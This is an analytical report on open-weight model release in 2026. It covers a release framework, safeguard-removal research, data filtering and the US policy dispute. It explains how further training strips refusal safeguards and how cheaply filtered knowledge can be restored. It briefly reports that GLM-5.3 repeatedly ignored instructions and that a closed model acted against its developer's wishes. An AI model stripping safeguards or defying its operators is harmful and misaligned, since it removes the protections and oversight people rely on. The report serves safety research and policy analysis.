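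### The framework that Z.ai helped to write

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework for deciding when to release open weights, written by Tse and colleagues. It asks developers to weigh four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment (E): where and under what conditions people run the model. With open weights this could be a hospital, a hobbyist's computer or a criminal's server.
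- Threat source (T): who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to organisations with as much money and computing power as the developer.
- Enabling capability (C): the abilities that make the harm possible.
- Societal resilience (R): how well people can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no formula or numbers. That judgement can change over time, so a model that is too dangerous to release while most browsers are vulnerable might be acceptable once their developers have fixed them.

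The threshold at which a model counts as dangerous is lower for open weights, because they reach every kind of user at once without the controls a host can use to reduce the risk. Developers should therefore judge C by the most that a capable attacker could get out of the model after further training. By this reasoning, GLM-5.3 could be a more dangerous release than Fable 5, even though Fable 5 is better at hacking. Tse and colleagues allow that thresholds might rise again if the people who use open models become good at finding and fixing problems together.

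The result of the assessment puts a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies without safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and follow-up |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protection | Release in stages, restrict access, or offer hosted access while assessing the weights |
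| Red | The risk is unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, its developer can't undo the release and has to rely on hosting sites, defenders and governments. The border between yellow and red therefore matters most for a model like GLM-5.3.

### Whether eleven days were enough

The framework appeared almost three months after the release, so Z.ai could not have followed it, but it is reasonable to judge the release by standards the company later endorsed. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, so the company was partly assessing its own release.

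The release procedure fits the yellow zone. Partners tested the model before its public release, and hosted access came before the weights. Z.ai also retested the model's hacking skills after changing only its later training, as the framework calls for. The retest proved necessary because that training more than doubled the ExploitBench score.

In substance, the release falls short of the framework, which treats a worst-case test as necessary before publishing weights. OpenAI had run such a test on gpt-oss a year earlier. Z.ai's model card reports many benchmark scores but no such test, and it doesn't specify a level of danger at which the company would have withheld the weights. The partners' work produced a list of flaws in other people's software, which is useful to defenders but doesn't measure what an attacker could do with an altered copy of the model.

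GLM-5.3 shows why the worst case matters. It shares a base model with GLM-5.2, so further training was enough to raise GLM-5.2's abilities to a much higher level. Another well-funded group with the June weights might have achieved some of the same gain. By the framework's logic, Z.ai should have assessed in June how much further training could improve GLM-5.2's hacking ability, as well as testing its ability at the time.

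The safeguards could not make up for this. If attackers could bypass them most of the time, GLM-5.3's staged release protected people only until 25 August. From then on, the model was as risky as it would have been without safeguards, and the framework allows a full release under those conditions only for models in the green zone. From the published evidence, it is hard to see how GLM-5.3 belonged in that zone.

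Z.ai's eleven-day pause was also too short to do much for resilience. It gave some maintainers time to repair some of the 2,436 flaws, but the repairs also needed time to reach users. The gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 had given defenders four months, and the pause added less than a tenth to that.

A longer delay would have kept the weights from defenders, who had good uses for them, as Hugging Face's experience shows. Another developer might also have published an equally capable model in the meantime, since the best previous open model on Z.ai's list had come out only four weeks earlier. But OpenAI's researchers had warned about this kind of rapid succession with gpt-oss. In Z.ai's figures, the best ExploitBench score for an open model rose from 24.4% in June to 32.2% in July and 54.4% in August, more than doubling in ten weeks. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review such cumulative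 trends, but leave each company to decide when the total has become too high.

The framework also deliberately leaves out loss of control, because its contributors saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. AsiaOne reports that, in separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a closed model can also act against its developer's wishes, but OpenAI could switch its models off, while nobody can switch off every copy of GLM-5.3.

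Tse and colleagues think the most promising protection that lasts after release is keeping hazardous material out of the training data. This would probably have done little to stop GLM-5.3 from learning to build cyberattacks, because the model got much of its skill by practising on software, and learning to repair programs also teaches a good deal about how to break them.

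## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model before release

Filtering is hard for GLM-5.3 because the model learned so much through practice. It may be easier in biology, since most facts specific to biological weapons appear in a small share of the scientific literature. A developer could keep that literature out of the training text and publish a model that is capable in everything else. This would also fit the rules of open source, because the developer could use the MIT licence rather than add a ban on weapons use, which would violate the Open Source Definition.

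### Why refusals come off

A model acquires its knowledge, some of it dangerous, during pre-training, and developers teach it to refuse requests only afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the workings of neural networks, reports the argument that this later training often adds only a "wrapper", which suppresses abilities without removing them. Further training can remove the wrapper, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss and others did with GLM-5.3. This takes little work, because the model only has to change how it responds and does not have to learn any biology.

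Some researchers have tried to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which they call unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that a very small amount of further training has brought it back.

Tamper-resistant training instead aims to make removing a safeguard almost as expensive as training a new model. In one common approach, developers simulate attacks during training and adjust the model's weights so that the attacks achieve little. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened in different ways. For each kind of tampering, the testers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. They rated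 answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (a specific and convincing reply). Every model, including the five hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step adjusts the weights once after a small batch of text. But Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other people test them.

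### The Deep Ignorance experiment

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge could comply with every harmful request and still be of little help. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mostly from EleutherAI and AISI, tried to build such a model. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with dangerous biology removed.

The researchers built the filter in two stages. First, they had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible military uses, and a program searched the training text for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, almost 92% of the main training text, passed immediately. Second, they trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish papers on dangerous biology from those that merely mention a pathogen.

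In practice, the word list alone filtered the main text, removing 8.42% of documents. Only one version used the classifier, for the last 50 billion tokens, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested the models on a public set of questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had less effect on the multiple-choice questions, but the filtered models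 still scored below the unfiltered one.

The filtered models showed no apparent loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge, and they retained school and college-level biology. But the unfiltered model was weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once it could answer half the questions on the original biology test, so the experiment can't show how filtering would affect a leading model.

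They then trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after initial training. The same amount of training on encyclopaedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful topics.

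The main weakness was that the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract along with the question. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence or combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

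O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. That is reassuring if the model can only repeat what is on the page, but less so if it can explain the paper to a beginner, combine it with twenty others and plan the work. A filtered model can still use papers supplied to it, which is a weakness of filtering but also has a benefit, since a vaccine laboratory could supply its own papers and lose little.

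### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of 10,000 steps takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs $50, if the attacker already has suitable text. Training the original model would cost about $70,000 at the H100 rent and efficiency used earlier for GLM-5, so an attacker can restore the missing knowledge for less than a thousandth of that.

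Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, ran a similar experiment on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. Their developers already rely on filtering, and the open version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but largely preserved their performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Further training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

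That was between 0.25% and 0.42% of the computing used to train the model in the first place. In the Deep Ignorance experiment the share was about 0.06%. If the same shares applied to GLM-5's $21 million training run, restoring a filtered subject would cost

0.0006 × $21 million ≈ $12,000

at the low end and about $90,000 at the high end. Such a sum would put off a hobbyist but not an organised criminal group. The estimate is rough, because researchers disagree about how the share changes with size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training to recover. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the opposite for language models.

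Only one person has to restore the knowledge, since they can publish the result for others to download. Filtering therefore gives the best protection where the missing text is hard to collect. Viral sequences are in public databases, so removing them from the training data gives little protection of this kind. Removing practical laboratory knowledge that few people have written down gives more. O'Brien and colleagues kept their collection of removed documents private to make the knowledge harder to restore, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as to models.

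Companies say little about their filters. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the Deep Ignorance experiment, told Fortune that companies keep such details secret to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. In OpenAI's worst-case test, which gave gpt-oss extra training and a web browser, the model still came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, Zhang reports. Either the filter missed a good deal, or the training and browser made up for what it removed.

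Even so, a filter that uses less than 1% of the training compute is worth having. It prevents people who can neither gather the missing text nor train a model from getting dangerous knowledge from the model, at least until someone shares a copy with that knowledge restored. The protection also survives harmless retraining, so a hospital or school that adapts the model won't remove it by accident.

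### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants a version with advanced virology for vaccine researchers and another without it for the public would have to train twice. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get both versions from a single training run. The research company AE Studio did the work with Anthropic. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the method as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

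The method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), collects each sensitive subject in its own part of the network:

1. Engineers sort the training text into general text and one set for each sensitive subject. In the main test the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.
2. They add a small module of extra neurons for each subject to every layer of the network. In the main test, each module was a tenth the size of the block it sat beside.
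3. When the model trains on virology text, it predicts the next token with its general weights and the virology module together, while the other modules stay off. The correction always changes the virology module. It changes the general weights only some of the time, which in the main test meant half of the batches.
4. When the model trains on general text, the general weights learn as usual. In a fifth of the batches, the engineers also switch on one module at random, so that the model works well with or without it.
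5. After training, they delete the modules for any subject they want to leave out.

The output of such a block is

output = G(x) + m₁M₁(x) + m₂M₂(x) + m₃M₃(x) + m₄M₄(x)

where x is the input, G the general block and M₁ to M₄ the four modules. Each m is 1 if the module is present and 0 if the engineers have deleted it. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 different models from one training run.

The researchers compared each result with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model did as well as the ordinary one had after 60% of its training. In a small trial on children's stories, they deleted the module for stories about deadlines. GRAM then scored 0.61 on such stories and averaged 0.95 on topics whose modules they kept. A model that had never seen a story about a deadline still scored 0.65, because most of what it needs to predict one is plain English.

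The main test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each sensitive subject. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, with little loss elsewhere. GRAM did much better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the data. The filter then let unlabelled sensitive text through as general text, and the filtered models scored 0.85 on subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text too. This could matter in practice, since nobody can label trillions of tokens without mistakes.

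The evidence that the removal lasts is weaker. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted subjects with about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They call this a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with more tokens. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters. They measured how well the models predicted text, not what people could do with them, and did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company has not used the method in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

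A developer that wants only to publish a safer model could filter its training data. In the main test, training a filtered model and then adding a small attachment for each sensitive subject gave similar results. A developer that also wants to sell the full version could publish the model without its modules or attachments and offer hosted access to them to customers it has checked. A rival host could download the public version but not the part that drug companies and security firms might pay most for. This could ease the problem that Z.ai and Moonshot face, though no developer has tried it.

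### Facts, skills and general learners

Rathi and Radford give the best evidence that a model can be kept from learning one subject while still learning a closely related one. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, and they filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, so an article on farming could lose a sentence about disease and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. On medical text, it performed like an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was only about 1/30.

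The factor grew with the size of the model. If it merely stayed at 7,000 for a model like GLM-5, that model's grasp of the missing subject would match an unfiltered model trained with

(6.8 × 10²⁴) ÷ 7,000 ≈ 10²¹ FLOP

which is less than a twentieth of the computing behind each Deep Ignorance model.

These measures are relative, but the danger depends on what a model can actually do. Roland and colleagues note that their larger models were still better than their smaller ones at the removed subjects. Maiwald and colleagues found the same with proteins. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those that had seen no viral proteins still improved 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of viral mutations. But when the researchers removed only some families of viruses, the models did worse mainly on those families, so general skill did not fully replace examples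 of each family.

A capable model can also learn a subject from a few scattered examples. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English pages, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrase quoted in them. A more capable model may need fewer examples, so its filter would have to miss less.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Experiments with image generators fit this view. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that generators trained without unsafe images still produced some, and that further training on safe images alone made them produce more unsafe images. Presumably they could combine harmless things they had learned into something harmful.

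Skill at finding software flaws looks more like these tendencies than like a set of facts. Good programmers have to recognise mistakes, and many security flaws are ordinary mistakes. The results from GRAM's cybersecurity module don't contradict this, because the researchers tested how well the model predicted academic papers on security, not whether it could find a flaw in a program. They had filled the module with such papers and left ordinary code in the general text. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

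An AGI would be even harder to protect this way. People who do intellectual work regularly learn new subjects by reading, and a system able to do most of that work would have to do the same. The Deep Ignorance models could already use a supplied abstract to answer a question. An AGI could carry out a whole project using papers that someone gave it or that it found itself. Leaving facts out would then delay an attacker, perhaps for a long time where the facts are unpublished and the AGI has to work them out by experiment. A developer could try to make the system unable to learn the missing subjects at all, but this would probably also make it worse at learning related subjects, and the system would no longer be an AGI in those fields.

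## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

If developers can't reliably remove a dangerous ability from a model, someone has to decide whether they may publish the model. That question became a political fight in the United States in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, but the main positions were older.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some highly capable models will be too risky to open, at least at first. They accepted that open code had helped defenders more than attackers in ordinary software. But they expected the balance to shift with AI, because attackers can retrain a published model, while faults in a model take a lot of work to find and fix, and nobody can make users install the repair. They recommended staged release and special access for researchers and auditors, and thought a model might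 become safe to publish later, once society had better defences.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. Supporters of open models objected that a developer could be liable for what others did with a modified copy, unless they had spent at least $10 million modifying it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September because it singled out the most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. His objection had merit, since a model like GLM-5 falls well below both thresholds.

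In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the U.S. Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify limits or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that officials monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

### July 2026

Moonshot began offering K3 on its own servers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The model came close to the best American models at general work and cost much less to use. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were again considering measures that could amount to a ban on leading Chinese models.

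Officials had tried to restrict Chinese models the year before. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at their open models. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared regulation would slow innovation stopped all of these plans, but some of them had since left the government.

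In public, the administration took a narrower position. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended open weights and ordinary distillation but called large-scale covert distillation unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations.

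The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined K3 before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, placed it ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 but far behind the strongest American models. The table includes some exact scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

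| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests the institutes could run, so they based their overall rating of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. AISI planned a fuller comparison once the weights were public.

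The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Someone who couldn't bypass a closed model's safeguards might therefore have got more help from K3 than from a stronger model.

The Decoder suggests distillation could explain why K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so its models' answers would contain few examples of hacking for Moonshot to copy. This pattern is consistent with Kratsios's accusation but doesn't prove it. Moonshot may instead have given K3 little practice at building exploits. Such practice helped Z.ai's GLM-5.3 overtake K3 within five weeks.

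On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his first post on X to share an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reports that it had 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and a version from later that month lists about 270. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying.

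Anthropic replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He most feared that an authoritarian government would have stronger AI than America's, and he said it might train a model in secret for its army and never publish it. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would misuse powerful models. He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not prevent this, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter limits on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

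### Competition, control and defence

Both sides therefore rejected a general ban, and Amodei accepted much of the letter's argument about access, competition and customers' control. They disagreed mainly about safety.

The most visible benefit of open-weight models is competition. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but without these models many customers would depend on a few closed suppliers. A rule confined to the most capable models would preserve most of this competition, but it would remove the competitors that the leading companies have most reason to fear. K3 threatened those companies' prices because it was nearly as good as their own models.

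Customers who run their own copy of a model can keep their data private and adapt the model to their work. They also don't need permission from a supplier or a government. Washington's June order against Fable was a stronger argument for running one's own copy than anything in the letter. But having the weights doesn't let a customer predict everything the model will do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

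The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. In cybersecurity, those models don't necessarily need open weights. While the best closed models remain months ahead of open ones, a defender with access to one has better tools than an attacker with a downloaded model. But that access can be hard to get, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Closed developers could meet much of this need by giving more researchers and security teams access.

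Biology is Amodei's best counterexample. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply covid vaccines. The letter doesn't mention biology, and its example of defenders using open models comes from cybersecurity.

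Amodei wants testing before release to determine which fields favour attackers. Tests can measure how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, but officials would also need evidence of how fast a country could produce and distribute a vaccine, which the tests can't provide.

The signatories also argue that outsiders make open models safer by examining them, as programmers do with open-source software. Scientists need open weights for much of this work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". But finding a fault doesn't repair the copies already in use. Seger and colleagues propose giving researchers and auditors special access without publishing the weights. That lets the developer choose who examines the model and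 sometimes edit their reports, as OpenAI could with METR's report on gpt-oss. Special access is a poor substitute for open inspection of an ordinary model, but it is reasonable for a model that could help kill a great many people.

The signatories admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, yet they want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". This rule is sensible for a hosted model, which its developer can withdraw after the first harm. If the weights are open, however, people will already have copies by the time a harm is demonstrated. Amodei's demand for tests before release deals with this problem better, although a developer would also need to know in advance which results should stop publication.

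### Who stands to gain

Forlini (2026) argues in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that some of the lobbying probably reflects real concern, but that everyone who spoke against a ban also had a business reason. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. Replit builds programming tools on other companies' models, so open models give it cheaper and more adaptable options, and its president, Michele Catasta, openly welcomed the pressure on prices. Microsoft and Amazon sell the computing power that customers use to run models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which also signed, invest in start-ups that build on open models.

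OpenAI opposed a ban, but around the time of the letter it had also joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, Axios reports. Forlini suspects that OpenAI opposed the ban because it didn't want officials deciding which models companies could offer. It had already had to work closely with the government before releasing a model in June.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and all three of its proposals would affect its competitors. Limits on chips and distillation would slow Chinese laboratories, and a large company can bear the cost of compulsory tests more easily than a small one. Amodei would reduce that advantage by exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. David Sacks, still an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source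 competition". An unnamed source told Axios that these laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for a ban every three to five months. Amodei denies that Anthropic did this, and no public evidence settles the matter. Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake, so motive is a poor basis for choosing between their positions.

### What would work on a model published abroad

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that limits on American developers can keep capable models from people who want to misuse them. "What's the alternative?" he asked Hall, noting that attackers could get similar models elsewhere. Most of the strongest open models in 2026 were Chinese, so each proposal has to overcome this objection.

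| Remedy | A model published in the United States | A model published abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Could stop a dangerous release, if compulsory | Could warn defenders, but needs the other government's help to stop a release |
| Limits on chips sold to China | No direct effect | Could slow later models, but not affect copies already public |
| Limits on distillation | Could stop unauthorised copying of closed models | Could slow developers that rely on such copying |
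| Staged access | Gives defenders time before the weights come out | Works only if the developer agrees or its government insists |
| Public money for safer open models | Pays developers to build in protections | Gives honest users another choice, but attackers can ignore it |
| Ban on American companies' use | Would remove legitimate users and much of the revenue | Protects those companies from hidden flaws, but doesn't stop attackers |
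| Preparing society | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm in the same way |

The institutes that tested K3 had no power over its developer, Moonshot. They published their results four days before Moonshot released the weights. If they had found that K3 could help design a pathogen, they could have warned health authorities but could not have stopped the release. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

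He expects more from chip controls. He argues that China makes too few advanced chips to build stronger models than America's without American hardware. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. But a developer can make a dangerous model without leading the world. By the earlier estimate, GLM-5's final training run took 7.7 million chip-hours, or a month on about 11,000 H100s. To prevent training on that scale, controls would have to catch fairly small amounts of chip smuggling or renting.

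Chip limits may even encourage developers to publish weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese companies with few chips struggle to serve their users while training the next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve some of those users.

Distillation makes chip limits less effective because training on a stronger model's answers takes less computing than training from scratch. Amodei says it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American leaders. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says that in October 2026 Anthropic reported new distillation attempts and made it harder for users to extract its models' reasoning, partly by stopping them from altering the conversation history. If The Decoder's explanation of K3 is right, distillation from a well-guarded model copies general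 ability more readily than hacking skill. Preventing distillation would then protect America's lead more than it would directly prevent misuse, though a weaker general model would also be a worse starting point for later training in attacks.

Companies abroad have already staged access, but only with short delays. Moonshot and Z.ai each waited eleven days between launching a model and publishing its weights. A longer wait would give defenders more time, but a company would lose customers if its competitors didn't wait too.

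Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, in which the US government would set standards for performance and safety and promise a payment to any American developer whose open model met them. This would help developers raise money for models that they have to give away. Hedlin estimates that the scheme would need tens of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion would cover about 16 years of Z.ai's research spending at its rate in early 2026. He also proposes that agencies favour secure American open models, and that closed laboratories sell open developers the right to train on their models' answers.

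Of the proposals, this one best addresses who pays, and it could spread safer methods to other countries. Hedlin adds that America would have more credibility in negotiating rules for open models if it had leading ones of its own. But someone planning an attack could still use a less safe model. The plan also depends on protections that survive retraining, and researchers have so far built only partial ones.

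Only preparation protects against every copy of a model, wherever the copy came from. Companies can repair software faster, and governments can stockpile protective equipment, watch for new diseases and arrange vaccine production in advance. This is slow and expensive. Limits on chips and distillation can delay dangerous models by a few months, but the delay will reduce the harm only if people use that time to prepare.

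### What Washington had decided by December 2026

The Trump administration chose voluntary tests and exempted open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency, says that Trump signed an order in June giving the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed companies its testing framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go to the government, but Xinhua's sources thought that open models might also face review if their abilities rose sharply.

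The government asked to test closed models but exempted open-weight ones, even though only closed models can be withdrawn after release. The framework was never meant to stop Chinese developers, who had no reason to cooperate with it. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the administration seemed to fear a closed "oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

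In September, members of Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Zhou reports that, as of 15 October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. A listing would have had limited effect on published weights, because it restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and the model still appeared on Hugging Face, which is based in New York. A listing might still deter cautious customers and make it harder for the company to get American technology.

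On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule addressed the rental gap in export law but came too late to affect K3.

Four days later the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They had questioned Airbnb, Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and DoorDash, a food-delivery company that had signed the July letter. The chairmen compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American telephone companies had bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly right, because a company can keep running a downloaded model after its supplier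 disappears, and switching to another model requires no work on radio towers. But the committees say that replacing a model can still take months, and that a model may be hard to trace if it passes into other products under a new name.

The committees also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool driven by a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence of harm than the laboratory tests, but it doesn't show that the attack depended on open weights. DeepSeek's models are also available through the company's own servers, where it could have closed the attacker's account.

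*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main proposals among the committees' twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, regular tests of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that records the models inside a product. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This bar makes sense as protection against hidden flaws or dependence on China, because it would apply to the organisations at risk. It would not stop criminals from using the models, and it would not take effect until the government or Congress adopted it. At the start of December, the United States had no general ban on open weights, and Meta and Amazon had begun to supply strong American alternatives without waiting for the public money.

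### China's position

On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many listeners took this as a promise to keep publishing models. Webster points out that Xi then called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

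China gains a good deal from openness. Webster lists foreign goodwill, customers for Chinese cloud companies, and attention that helps start-ups attract money and staff. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies while Washington restricts China's access to chips. *Two Loops*, by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, adds that wide use of the models in factories and robots could produce specialised data that American developers would find hard to match.

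The House Homeland Security Committee believes China is using state funds and subsidised computing in a plan to make other countries dependent on it. China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But state money doesn't fully explain why Chinese companies release open models, because the national AI fund is only a small investor in DeepSeek, and companies such as Moonshot have commercial reasons to publish theirs.

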